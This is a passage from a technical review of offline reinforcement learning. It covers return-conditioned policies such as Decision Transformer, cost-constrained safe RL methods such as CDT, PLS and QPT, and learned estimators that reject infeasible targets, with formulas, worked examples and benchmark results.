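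The experiment is good evidence that the separate token matters, but weaker evidence about attention, because other parts of the design could produce the same result. In the robot tasks, Chen and colleagues rescale each token to a standard size before the transformer processes it. Once the requested return is large enough, increasing it tenfold barely changes the token, so the network never receives an extreme input. If DT-Concat keeps this rescaling, a large requested return dominates the shared token and shrinks the part that describes the state. The policy could then fail because the state hardly affects its actions, whether or not attention can ignore the return.

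A policy may also need the target return less when its input includes earlier steps. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer did much worse on Atari when given only the current step, with its Pong score falling from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that earlier steps help the network identify which policy produced the actions. If so, the network can continue at that policy's level of skill without relying on the target return.

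Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the difference between two successive returns-to-go is a past reward. Under standard assumptions, past rewards add nothing useful to the observations and actions, so only the latest return-to-go should matter. Their model removes the returns from the sequence and uses the latest one to scale and shift the features from which the network computes its action. Its average score across the nine D4RL datasets is 82.6, compared with 75.0 for Decision Transformer.

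Letting the return directly affect the action therefore doesn't necessarily hurt performance at ordinary targets. It might hurt performance at targets outside the range of the data, because the scale and shift in this model are linear in the return and grow without limit. The benchmark scores don't cover such targets.

Decision Transformer tolerates high targets, but it can still be unreliable. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that the model's performance can degrade over long runs because the recent history it reads stops resembling the training data. In one maze task, a separate network that predicts the next state made unusually large errors for long stretches of the run. A return-to-go that stays too high could be one cause of this mismatch.

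### Two changes to training

Nguyen and colleagues propose two remedies, which together they call ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC). Trajectory weighting makes the network train more often on episodes with high returns. It samples an episode τ with return r_τ with probability

p(τ) ∝ f(r_τ)/(f(r_τ) + λ) · exp(−|r_τ − r*|/κ)

Here f is how common that return is in the data, and r* is the highest return, in practice taken to be the dataset maximum. A small κ concentrates training on the best episodes, while a large λ keeps the sample closer to the original mix. To apply the formula, they sort episodes into 20 groups by return, use it to choose a group, and pick a random episode from that group. They set λ to 0.01 and κ to the difference between the highest return and the 90th percentile.

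Suppose half of all episodes fall in a group 5κ below the maximum, and one in a thousand falls in the top group. The lower group gets a weight of 0.98 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.0066, and the top group gets 0.091. The program samples from the top group about 14 times as often as from the lower group, although the lower group holds 500 times as many episodes.

Conservative regularisation trains the policy on inflated requests. For each episode in the top 5% by return, the program adds a random amount ε to the return-to-go at every step and penalises any departure from the recorded action:

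C = E[ 1(r_τ > r₉₅) · (1/T) Σₜ (aₜ − π(sₜ, ωₜ^ε))² ]

ω^ε(t) = (g(t) + ε)/(H − t + 1)

The first factor is 1 for episodes above the 95th percentile and 0 for all others. The program draws ε uniformly between r* − r_τ and r* − r_τ + √12·σ, so the inflated return requested at the start is never below the dataset maximum. The full objective is L_RvS + α·C, with α = 1.

In the 100-step example, if a recorded episode earned 290 and ε is 210, the inflated request starts at 500. If the episode earned 3 in its last step, the request there is 213, and the network is still trained to produce the recorded action. Because ε stays constant, training includes the same late rise that an excessive target causes when the policy runs.

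Nguyen and colleagues got poor results when they applied the penalty to the top half of the episodes in the medium-replay data, or to all of them, because this tied high requests to mediocre actions.

They evaluated every version on the nine datasets with the expert return as its target.

| Training of RvS | Average over nine datasets | Halfcheetah, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | −0.4 |
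| Trajectory weighting only | 61.7 | −0.8 |
| Conservative regularisation only | 73.1 | 36.8 |
| Both (CWBC) | 76.5 | 40.4 |

The regularisation penalty prevents the collapse. Weighting alone improved performance at high targets on walker2d but lowered the overall average, and it helped consistently only when combined with the penalty. The pattern reverses in the AntMaze navigation tasks, where the return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so choosing a target is not a problem. The penalty left the average success rate at about 18%, while weighting raised it to 29%.

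Part of CWBC's gain on the locomotion tasks only recovers what RvS loses when its target isn't tuned for each dataset. With that tuning, RvS averages 71.7 on the same nine datasets in the results of Emmons and colleagues, so CWBC's advantage is about 5 points, not 12. Plain imitation of the best tenth of the episodes, with no command, averages 74.0. CWBC's lead over imitation comes mainly from the medium-replay data, where CWBC averages 67.0 and imitation averages 59.7.

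Decision Transformer's average rose from 66.7 to 71.9 with CWBC, but this is weaker evidence because the 66.7 baseline was low. Chen and colleagues reported 74.7 for the unmodified model on these datasets, and Wang and colleagues list results that average 75.0.

### Capping the request

A simpler remedy is to cap the requested return. Nguyen and colleagues compared four targets for RvS on walker2d: 0.8 and 1.0 times the highest return in the dataset, and 1.0 and 2.0 times the expert return. The best target was 0.8 times the dataset maximum on medium, and the full maximum on medium-replay and medium-expert. CWBC used the expert return as its target on all three datasets and matched or beat the best RvS result on each. The RvS results cover only one robot, but they are consistent with the finding of Emmons and colleagues that each dataset needs its own target.

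Capping the starting request also doesn't stop the drift. In the example above, a request of 300 was feasible at the start, yet the RvS command still reached 102 when the policy earned 2 per step. To prevent this, the program would have to clip ω at every step, for instance to 3. Even then, a fixed limit would not account for the state. A walking robot that has stumbled may be unable to earn 3 per step for a while, even if that rate was common in training.

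Nguyen and colleagues also object that a cap at the dataset maximum rules out extrapolation, whereas their penalty only discourages it. They are right in principle, since a return can be feasible even if no recorded episode reached it. Their evidence from Qbert and Seaquest is less convincing. CWBC scored well above the dataset maximum in both games with a target five times that maximum, and its normalised scores were 19.1 and 1.4. But the network that Chen and colleagues trained with no return input scored 17.3 and 2.1, so the high target may have contributed little.

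Capping and conservative regularisation both make the policy less faithful to the requested return. Above a certain request, the policy behaves the same way however much more the operator asks for, which is what stability means in these experiments. An operator who asks for 500 may get 290, and one who asks for 400 gets the same. This is safer than a collapse, but the command no longer controls the outcome. The program can still measure the shortfall, which equals the return-to-go left at the end of the episode.

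### Returns that depend on luck

Requesting a higher reward can make a policy earn less, even when the request is within the recorded range. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a risky action earns 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the data contain both actions, every recorded episode that earned 10 used the risky one. A policy asked for 10 imitates those episodes, so it always takes the risky action and earns 1 on average. It would have earned 5 if asked for 5.

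In general, a policy trained to imitate the actions that preceded a return R follows

π(a | s, R) ∝ β(a | s) · P(R | s, a)

where β is how often the data contain action a in state s. The formula favours actions that sometimes lead to R, even if they usually lead to much less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as choosing actions for the upper tail of their returns instead of their average. In the example, clipping to the dataset maximum makes things worse, because the maximum is the lucky 10.

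The benchmark results above hardly test this problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) notes that offline methods had mostly been evaluated on deterministic or nearly deterministic tasks. It also states in its subtitle that Decision Transformer and RvS fail in stochastic environments. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) still lists reliance on luck among the main limitations of return-conditioned methods.

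### Choosing or checking the number automatically

Asking for too little reward is also a problem because the policy may then imitate mediocre episodes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed starting return-to-go cannot be both high and present in the data throughout an episode. They favour methods in which a second network predicts a suitable value from the current state. The predicted value falls after an unlucky step, so reward the policy failed to earn is not carried forward into later requests. However, the operator no longer chooses the value, and the policy just aims for a high return.

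Raising the target return does not give the policy better actions than those it has seen. Lin and colleagues built a one-state task with reward 1 − a², where the best action is a = 0. They removed all examples with |a| of 0.5 or less, so no recorded reward reached 0.75. A reward of 1 was feasible but absent from the data. Decision Transformer showed little ability to find the missing action, and predicting the return-to-go did not solve the problem. A critic, a network that estimates the value of an action, helped because the program could adjust the action in the direction that raised the estimate.

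Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, keep the operator's number and use a value estimate to check the response. They call a target g feasible if some action available in the current situation has an expected return equal to g or arbitrarily close to it. Their system, Doctor, samples several targets near g, generates an action for each, estimates the value Q of each action and executes

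a* = the candidate with the smallest |Q(a) − g|

The rule selects the candidate a* whose estimated value is closest to the requested return g. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the true value of a* is at most 2ε further from g than that of the best candidate. When g is higher than anything the agent can earn, the rule selects the candidate with the highest estimated value. When Pei and colleagues removed some high-return episodes from the locomotion data, Doctor's returns stayed closer to the requested returns than those of other return-conditioned models.

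The check can only choose among the actions the generator proposes. If the target is far beyond the returns in the data, so are the nearby targets Doctor samples, and every proposed action may be poor. Doctor's estimates are also less reliable then, because it learns them only from recorded actions. Doctor improves control where high returns are rare in the data, but its design does not guarantee a sensible action for an arbitrarily large target.

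## Asking for high reward and low cost at once

A command can ask for a reward and also limit what the policy may do to earn it. Research on safe reinforcement learning models the limit with a second number that the environment returns at each step, called the cost. A delivery robot, for example, might earn a reward of 1 for each parcel and incur a cost of 1 for each second it spends above the speed limit. The policy should then

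maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where R(τ) and C(τ) are the total reward and total cost of trajectory τ, and κ is the cost limit. Such a command can be infeasible even if each part is attainable alone. The robot may be able to deliver 90 parcels in a shift, and it may be able to keep its speeding to 10 seconds, but not in the same shift.

Many methods fix the cost limit κ before training and penalise the policy whenever its estimated cost exceeds κ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that these methods need new training for every new limit and are sensitive to errors in the cost estimate. Overestimating every policy's reward by the same amount doesn't change which one ranks first, but underestimating every policy's cost by the same amount can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit.

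The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a Decision Transformer that takes the cost limit as part of the command. At each step it also receives a cost-to-go, which is the part of the limit not yet used. The operator can change the limit without retraining the model, but can also request a reward and a limit that conflict.

### The reward frontier

To identify conflicting requests, Liu and colleagues use the trajectories in the training data. The reward frontier is the highest reward that any recorded trajectory earned at a total cost of exactly κ:

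RF(κ) = max R(τ) over trajectories with C(τ) = κ

They call a pair of reward ρ and cost κ infeasible if ρ > RF(κ). A related function, the Pareto frontier, gives the highest reward at a cost of κ or less:

PF(κ) = max R(τ) over trajectories with C(τ) ≤ κ

Suppose the robot's data contain three shifts, with (reward, cost) pairs of (40, 5), (60, 12) and (90, 30). Then RF(5) = 40, RF(12) = 60 and RF(30) = 90. RF(10) is undefined because no shift had a cost of exactly 10, but PF(10) = 40 because only the first shift had a cost of 10 or less. A target of (90, 10) therefore sets the reward 50 higher than any shift achieved within that cost limit.

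Both frontiers describe the data, not the environment, so a reward-cost pair above the frontier may still be feasible, as may a return above the dataset maximum.

### Attaching a conflicting request to a safe trajectory

CDT learns what to do with conflicting pairs from artificial examples, which a program adds to the data before training. The program draws a cost κ at random between the lowest and highest in the data, and a reward ρ between RF(κ) and a preset maximum. It then finds the most rewarding trajectory within the limit:

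τ* = the trajectory with the highest R(τ) among those with C(τ) ≤ κ

The program copies τ*, keeping its states and actions but adding ρ − R(τ*) to every return-to-go and κ − C(τ*) to every cost-to-go. The copy shows the network which actions to take for the request (ρ, κ). For the request (90, 10), τ* is the first shift, so the program adds 50 to each return-to-go and 5 to each cost-to-go.

| | Return-to-go, start | Return-to-go, end | Cost-to-go, start | Cost-to-go, end |
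|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded shift | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Relabelled copy | 90 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Unlike hindsight relabelling, this method deliberately supplies commands that the trajectory did not fulfil. ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning similarly inflates its requests, but this method chooses which trajectory to imitate by cost as well as reward.

The robot stays within the cost limit and gives up 50 of the 90 reward requested. The designer chose to put cost ahead of reward, and other rules would give different substitutes. The second shift exceeds the limit by 2 and earns 20 more reward. If the program picked the trajectory with the smallest straight-line distance from (90, 10), it would choose the third shift, which is 20 away but has three times the allowed cost. The first shift is the furthest away, at about 50. An operator who would accept 12 seconds of speeding for 20 more parcels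 can't learn from CDT's response that this option exists. Projection at run time computes a substitute when the request arrives and could show it to the operator, whereas CDT stores the substitution in the network's weights.

The relabelled copies also contain no examples of a negative cost-to-go, because the basic rule only selects trajectories within the cost limit. If the policy exceeds the limit when it runs, the cost-to-go becomes negative, and the network hasn't been trained to respond.

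A lucky trajectory can corrupt the rule. If one shift recorded (90, 4) because the streets happened to be empty, the program would attach many conflicting requests to it, and the policy would learn to drive that way on busy streets too. Liu and colleagues gave false low costs to a small share of the high-cost trajectories in data from a simulated drone, then tested two remedies. One samples from trajectories near the frontier instead of always using the best one. The other discards trajectories in sparse regions of the reward-cost plane. With 2% false records and a limit of 10, the average cost was 8.6 with sampling and 13.2 with the filter, compared with 5.8 on clean data.

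### Results and ablation in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five simulated tasks in which a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" robot moves along a corridor or in a circle. Each step that breaks a boundary or speed rule adds 1 to the episode's cost, which was limited to 10. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 100 is the highest.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
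|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 7.2 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 15.4 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy bonus | 82.5 | 7.4 | 1 of 5 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.0 | 45.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 44.2 | 5 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 3.9 | 0 of 5 |

Relabelling more than halved the average cost and lowered the reward by about two points. In a more direct test of conflicting commands, Liu and colleagues held the cost target fixed and raised the reward target. Without relabelling, the cost kept rising and eventually passed the limit. With relabelling, the cost stayed within the limit even at large reward targets, while the reward levelled off.

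Even a small conflict between reward and cost can produce a large violation. In the data for the running car, breaking the cost limit raises the best available reward by only 0.5% of the maximum. Yet on this task, Decision Transformer with a cost input reached a cost of about 118, and CDT with deterministic actions reached about 175. These results account for most of each method's high average cost in the table.

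CDT normally samples its actions from a probability distribution, and the entropy bonus rewards it for keeping that distribution broad. Liu and colleagues suggest that this randomness limits the damage from errors about unfamiliar actions. In their example, an unseen action has a cost of 10, but the policy wrongly predicts that it is safe and has the highest reward. A deterministic policy always takes this action, while a random policy that takes it half the time has an expected cost of 5. Randomness could therefore explain a lower average cost, but it doesn't make the policy safe, because the policy still takes the bad action half the time.

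Another way to deal with the conflict is to delete the "tempting" trajectories from the dataset, meaning those that broke the cost limit and earned more than the safe ones. Liu and colleagues did this on two tasks, and the average cost of an ordinary Decision Transformer, which has no cost input, fell from 35.8 to 9.7. However, the operator can no longer loosen the limit afterwards, because the data no longer include examples of earning more at a higher cost.

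The five tasks are a narrow test. The costs are averages over 20 episodes and three training runs, so single episodes may exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CDT has no rigorous safety guarantee and that poorly chosen targets can still degrade its performance.

### Requested and actual cost

Later measurements confirmed that the cost target does not reliably control the cost. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained CDT on nine tasks and varied the cost target while keeping the reward target at the highest return in the data. Some policies exceeded the cost target, some stayed far below it, and others exceeded some targets but stayed far below others. The table gives examples from their results, converted to average cost per episode.

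| Task | Cost when 20 requested | Cost when 40 requested |
|---|---|---|
| Ant moving in a circle | 45 | 32 |
| Ant running | 18 | 44 |
| Drone moving in a circle | 22 | 40 |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 2 | 22 |
| Walker2d with a speed limit | 0.2 | 0 |

The circling ant incurred less cost when the operator allowed more. A low cost is acceptable in itself, because the request sets an upper limit, but it can mean that the policy earned less reward than it could have. The hopper scored 0.68 with a requested cost limit of 20, on a scale where 1 is the highest return in the data. The same network scored 0.83 at a cost of about 8 with better targets.

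Requests for high reward and low cost often conflict, because the trajectories with the highest reward in the data tend to have a high cost. People commonly use the model this way, so the results reflect a typical user's experience.

Wachi and colleagues also derive a formula for the gap. Let z = (R, G) be the requested reward and cost, and J(z) the average reward and cost that the policy achieves. For n recorded trajectories of H steps each,

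J(z) ≈ z + (H²/√n)·F(z) + a small bias

where F is a random but smooth function of z. Four times as many trajectories would halve the middle term. The smoothness matters more for what follows, because it means that the results at one pair of targets carry information about nearby pairs.

The theorem assumes that the environment is nearly deterministic and that the recorded behaviour has a positive probability density of producing z from the starting state. An infeasible pair violates the second assumption. The formula therefore bounds the gap only for requests that the data support, which excludes a request like (90, 10).

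### Searching for targets that are safe to request

Wachi and colleagues' method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), tunes the requested reward and cost after the policy has been trained. The operator sets the real cost limit b, and PLS searches for the pair of requested values z that earns the most reward while keeping the actual average cost at or below b. If requesting a cost of 20 produces a cost of 45, PLS can request a lower one.

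PLS learns the relation between requested and actual results with two Gaussian processes, one for reward and one for cost. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value for each untried pair, together with a standard deviation that grows with the distance from the pairs already tried. The upper bound on the cost at z is

u(z) = μ(z) + α·σ(z)

with μ the prediction, σ the standard deviation and α a safety factor. For the j-th trial among |Z| candidate pairs, with an allowed failure probability Δ,

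α = √( 2·log( |Z|·j²·π² / (6Δ) ) )

where π is the number 3.14. With 1,000 candidates and Δ = 0.05, α is about 4.6 for the first trial and 5.5 for the tenth.

The search starts from pairs that the operator knows to be safe, usually modest ones. PLS runs the policy with a pair from the safe set, measures its reward and cost, and updates both models. A new pair z′ joins the safe set if some pair z already in it satisfies

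u(z) + L·d(z, z′) ≤ b

where d is the distance between the pairs and L is the fastest rate at which the actual cost can change with the targets. Suppose b = 20, a tested pair has an upper bound of 14, and L = 2. Every pair within a distance of 3 is then safe to try. PLS first tries the most uncertain pairs that could enlarge the set. Once little uncertainty remains, it looks for the pair with the highest reward.

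Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair PLS tries has an expected cost of at most b. They also prove that PLS comes close to the best reward available among the pairs it can safely reach. The safety proof assumes that the starting pair is safe, the Gaussian process's bounds hold, and the value of L is correct. The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed b.

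The experiments depart from these conditions. Wachi and colleagues chose the starting ranges by hand for each task, with cost targets between 0 and 5. They also set L to 0, following earlier work. Taken literally, this means that changing the targets never changes the cost, so a single safe pair would make every candidate safe. The program presumably checks the upper bound of each candidate directly, which is sensible but makes safety depend entirely on the accuracy of the Gaussian process. They concede that a few unsafe trials may occur, and their plots of the search include some.

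In the final results, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, whether the limit was 20 or 40. CDT exceeded the limit of 20 on two tasks and the limit of 40 on one. PLS used the same kind of trained network as CDT, so the improvement comes from the choice of targets. For the circling ant at a limit of 20, PLS reduced the cost from 45 to 15, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41.

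This safety requires running 20 episodes in the real environment for each pair, though PLS needs far fewer episodes than training a policy online would. If conditions change, the relation between requested and actual cost may also change, and the search would have to start again.

### Choosing a target at every step

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose targets without trial runs. Their model, QPT, has the same type of transformer as CDT and the same relabelled examples. It adds two kinds of value network, which learn from the recorded data. Qʳ(s, a) estimates the future reward after action a in state s, and Qᶜ(s, a) estimates the future cost. During training, they steer the transformer away from pure imitation:

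loss = imitation error − α₁·Qʳ + α₂·Qᶜ

where α₁ and α₂ set how much the estimates count.

When the policy runs, the program creates 50 candidate commands by adding random noise to the reward target. It leaves the cost target unchanged because the policy must stay within the cost limit. The transformer proposes an action for each candidate, and the program executes the action with the highest estimated reward, Qʳ, among those whose estimated cost, Qᶜ, fits within the remaining cost-to-go. For example, if 10 units of cost remain and three proposed actions have estimated (reward, cost) of (45, 6), (58, 9) and (75, 22), the program takes the second, because the third would exceed the remaining cost.

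QPT thus uses the reward target to generate candidates. Doctor, which checks return-conditioned actions with a value estimate, selects the action whose value is closest to the requested return. QPT selects for the most reward within the cost limit, so an operator cannot rely on it to produce a particular moderate reward.

The check depends on the accuracy of the cost estimate, and two details of the training tend to make that estimate too low. Hu and colleagues train two cost networks and use the lower prediction as the training target. This is a standard precaution for reward, where overestimates are the danger, but for cost the lower prediction is the less cautious one. The estimate also discounts later costs, while the remaining limit counts every cost in full. The selection rule has no solution when all 50 actions have estimated costs above the limit, so a working system needs a fallback,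 such as taking the action with the lowest estimated cost.

Hu and colleagues compared QPT with eight other methods on 38 tasks, including simulated driving, with a cost limit of 10. QPT's average cost was within the limit on every task, while their runs of CDT exceeded it on 15. Fourteen of those 15 were in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of navigation and speed-limit tasks. CDT stayed within the limit on all five tasks from its original evaluation, so they reproduced its 2023 result, but that result does not extend to many of the other tasks.

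| Task group | QPT reward | QPT cost | CDT reward | CDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.42 | 6.9 | 0.51 | 27.3 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.62 | 6.0 | 0.61 | 9.5 |
| MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.71 | 8.4 | 0.42 | 5.7 |

Staying within the limit sometimes left QPT with very little reward. On a task where a simulated car must press buttons while avoiding hazards, QPT scored −0.33, below the lowest return on the reward scale. Imitating safe trajectories scored −0.01 on the same task, with a lower cost.

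An ablation on the hopper task with a speed limit separates the effects of relabelling and target selection. The plain transformer earned a reward of 0.04 at a cost of 14.9. Relabelling alone raised the reward to 0.54 and cut the cost to 6.5, which supports the original finding of Liu and colleagues. Adding both value terms to training raised the reward to 0.69 and cut the cost to 5.1, and selecting among candidates when the policy ran brought them to 0.88 and 4.5. On one of the driving tasks, the same selection step raised the reward only from 0.49 to 0.50, and the reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 for anything from 1 to 100 candidates.

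The main comparison probably makes all the methods look safer than they would be in use. For each method and task, Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit in evaluation. Choosing a configuration by its test results favours lucky runs. On five of the nine driving tasks, QPT's reported cost was between 9.4 and 9.9, just under the limit of 10.

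## Estimating whether a target can be reached, and rejecting it when it cannot

QPT and Doctor use value estimates to choose among actions. A feasibility estimator can similarly screen the command itself. It predicts whether the agent can reach the target from its current state, and the system rejects the target if the prediction is too low. Most goal-conditioned agents already have a value function, but it is an unreliable feasibility estimator. Under a sparse reward, it estimates γʰ for a goal h steps away, so a value near zero should mean that the goal is out of reach, but the estimate is often wrong for the goals that the agent should reject.

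### Why a value function misjudges infeasible targets

Hindsight relabelling supplies only targets that the agent has reached, so the correct number of steps is finite in every training example. For an impossible target, the network extrapolates from targets that look similar. A picture of an impossible state may differ from a picture of a real one in a single grid cell, and the network may then predict about the same number of steps for both.

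Zhao and colleagues examine what this does to planners, which compare several targets before they act. A planner can score a target by

score = rewards on the way + γᴰ · V(end state)

where D is the number of steps the agent spends on the target and V is the value of the state in which it ends up. Many planners assume that this end state is the target itself.

Some cells in the sword-and-shield world contain lava, and stepping on it ends the episode. Suppose the agent holds both items and the safe route to the monster takes 30 steps. Defeating the monster earns a reward of 1, so with γ = 0.99 the route is worth 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. The planner also considers a cell that has the monster on one side and lava on the other three. No safe route reaches this cell, but if the value function estimates that it is 5 steps away, and the monster is one step further, the target scores 0.99⁶, or 0.94. The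 planner then chooses this target over the safe route and sends the agent towards the lava.

Underestimating the chance of reaching a target also does harm, because the planner may reject a reachable target in favor of a riskier alternative. A stricter filter is therefore not always safer.

### Planners that generate their own targets

Zhao and colleagues call a generator's infeasible proposals hallucinated. They test three agents that rely on a generator:

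- **Skipper** proposes a set of intermediate states, links them in a graph and picks the next target on the best route through it.
- **LEAP** searches for a short chain of subgoals that ends at the final goal, then passes the first subgoal to a low-level policy.
- **Dyna** uses its generator during training. The generator predicts the next state, and the agent updates its value function on these imagined steps as if they had happened.

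About 3% of the generator's proposals in the sword-and-shield world were states that cannot exist, and about 5% were real states that the agent could not reach from where it was. But a planner takes the candidate with the highest score, so one overrated infeasible candidate is enough to make it choose a bad target. If it compares 20 candidates and each has an independent 8% chance of being infeasible, the chance that at least one is infeasible is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%.

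In LEAP, one bad subgoal also makes the whole chain unusable. With three random subgoals, 22% of chains would contain at least one bad subgoal. The true share may be higher, because the search favours short chains and an impossible shortcut makes a chain look short. LEAP failed so often on maps of 12 × 12 cells that Zhao and colleagues could not analyse the results, so they moved it to 8 × 8 maps.

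In Dyna, an impossible next state has an arbitrary value, and the update passes that value on to real states.

Better training makes the generator propose fewer infeasible targets. A generator that learned only from later states of the same episode proposed far fewer unreachable states than one that learned from any state in the episode, because its examples never paired a state with an earlier one. But every version still produced some infeasible targets. Zhao and colleagues expect this of generative models in general, so they filter the proposals instead of trying to perfect the generator.

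### Learning the number of steps to a target

Their estimator is a separate network that they attach to an existing planner. It takes a state s and a target g and predicts the distribution of D, the number of steps the policy needs. Every recorded step from s to s′ provides a training example:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and infinite if the episode ends in s′ without satisfying it.

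The agent can learn which targets are infeasible without labels. Suppose the agent has picked up the sword and the target shows the agent without one. No later state satisfies the target, so no training example sets the distance to zero. During training, an estimate of 5 becomes 6, then 7, and keeps rising until it reaches the top of the scale.

The network outputs a histogram with 16 bins. The first 15 give the probability of arriving after exactly 1, 2, … 15 steps, and the last covers longer times and never arriving. The first τ bins sum to the probability of arriving within τ steps, so one network works for every time limit up to 15. The planner can also use the histogram to correct its scores. If the network assigns 60% to arriving in five steps and 40% to never arriving, the expected discount is 0.6 × 0.99⁵, or 0.57, instead of 0.95.

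Sixteen bins are enough for a planner that needs nearby subgoals, but would be too few for a user's distant command. Opposite corners of a 12 × 12 map are 22 moves apart even without lava, and the last bin holds both distant and impossible targets.

A target can also cover several states, such as every cell within one step of a given cell. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a target is infeasible only if all of its states are.

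### Supplying targets that the agent cannot reach

The distance estimate for an infeasible target rises only if training includes such targets, and ordinary hindsight relabelling rarely provides them. Zhao and colleagues therefore add two sources of infeasible targets, shown in the last two rows of the table.

| Source of the training target | What the estimator learns from it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
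| Later states of the same episode | Distances to what lies ahead | Anything the agent has left behind |
| Any state of the same episode | Short distances, forwards and backwards | States from other episodes |
| Any state recorded on the same map | Real states that are cut off, and long distances | States that cannot exist |
| The generator's own proposals | States that cannot exist, and some that are cut off | Distant targets that the generator rarely proposes |

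Suppose the agent took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. Relabelling across episodes can pair a state from the first, where the agent holds only the sword, with a target from the second, where it holds only the shield. The agent can never drop the sword, so the target is infeasible from that state. Relabelling within either episode could not produce this pair.

Only the generator can supply pictures of impossible states, but running it during training requires more computation. The extra sources also leave fewer examples of nearby, reachable targets, which matter most for planning. The standard mixture is half same-episode targets, a quarter same-map targets and a quarter generated ones.

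### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the estimator helps Skipper and LEAP on unfamiliar maps. They trained each agent on 50 maps with a lava setting of 0.4, then evaluated it on new maps with settings from 0.25 to 0.55. The agent started with neither item, at the edge furthest from the monster. They repeated each experiment 20 times and computed the true distances, which is possible in worlds this small. In a second grid world, the agent started with both items, so the only infeasible targets were states that cannot exist.

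The estimator significantly reduced Skipper's distance errors on infeasible targets. Skipper also chose such targets less often and succeeded more often on the new maps. LEAP improved too, especially in the second world. The best mixture for Skipper depended on the type of infeasible target. Same-map targets helped most in the sword-and-shield world, where cut-off states are the main problem, and generated targets helped most in the second world.

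Part of the improvement may come from better distance estimates rather than from rejecting targets. For LEAP in the sword-and-shield world, the mixture with the most generated targets worked best, even though cut-off states dominate there. Zhao and colleagues think this is because it also improved the distance estimates for reachable targets. Better estimates improve a planner's plans whether or not it rejects any targets.

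For Dyna, the program cancelled an imagined update if the estimated probability of reaching the next state in one step was below 5%. The learned values then came closer to the correct ones, and performance on the training maps improved. Earlier research had shown a similar benefit with a perfect filter, and this experiment shows that a learned filter can provide some of that benefit.

There is almost no evidence about the estimator outside grid worlds. Zhao and colleagues added it to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined sequences of encoded images, and ran it on Atari games. Encodings of the same scene rarely match exactly, so they checked approximately whether the agent had reached a target by comparing the encodings and the predicted rewards and values. The gain was negligible after 100,000 steps of play. They suspect that the encodings had not yet settled, but they lacked the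 computing power for longer runs.

Zhao (2025) revisits the same eight experiments in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and says their main limitation is that they cover only grid worlds and a few planning methods. Zhao also warns that the thesis's methods do not apply when the rules of the environment change in unknown ways. An estimator trained on dry ground would therefore be unreliable on ice. The method also does not cover agents whose target is to maximize some signal, because there is then no test of whether a state satisfies the target.

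### Inventing negative examples from recorded states

A robot that learns offline cannot try out targets, and it may also lack a generator. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) presents ProQ, a system that makes negative examples from the recorded states. ProQ plans routes through mazes along a set of waypoints and uses a classifier ψ to keep the waypoints out of the walls.

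To create a negative example, the program takes two recorded states and picks a random point on the straight line between them or on its extension beyond one end. Many of these points lie inside walls or outside the maze. Others lie in open corridors, so their negative label is wrong. Kobanda and colleagues correct for this by giving real states a weight λ and raising it until the classifier's output for them is close to 1. If p(x) is the density of recorded states at point x and q(x) the density of invented ones, the loss is lowest when

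ψ(x) = λ·p(x) / (λ·p(x) + q(x))

In an open area where q is twice p, a weight of 1 gives ψ = 0.33 and a weight of 38 gives 0.95. Inside a wall p is zero, so ψ is zero for any weight. ψ is also zero in an open corridor that nobody entered during data collection, so the classifier detects whether a place appears in the data rather than whether the agent can reach it. Kobanda and colleagues prove a guarantee for the classifier, but they assume that every reachable state lies close to a recorded one. The guarantee also excludes points within a certain distance of the data, so it may not cover a thin wall.

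The classifier receives a single state and no information about where the agent is, so it would accept "hold neither item" in the sword-and-shield world even after the agent had taken the sword. ProQ's other main component, a quasimetric, is better suited to that case. It is a learned distance that can differ by direction, as between climbing down a cliff and climbing back up. Training holds the distance between successive states at about 1 and pushes random pairs apart. The triangle inequality limits the distance to about n if a route of n steps exists. Without a route, the distance can grow until the training pressure fades at about 500. A very large distance can therefore indicate that the target cannot be reached from the current state.

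The distance still fails for places that don't exist. When Kobanda and colleagues removed the classifier, many waypoints drifted out of the largest maze, and routes could pass outside it. They show this on a map but do not compare success rates with and without the classifier.

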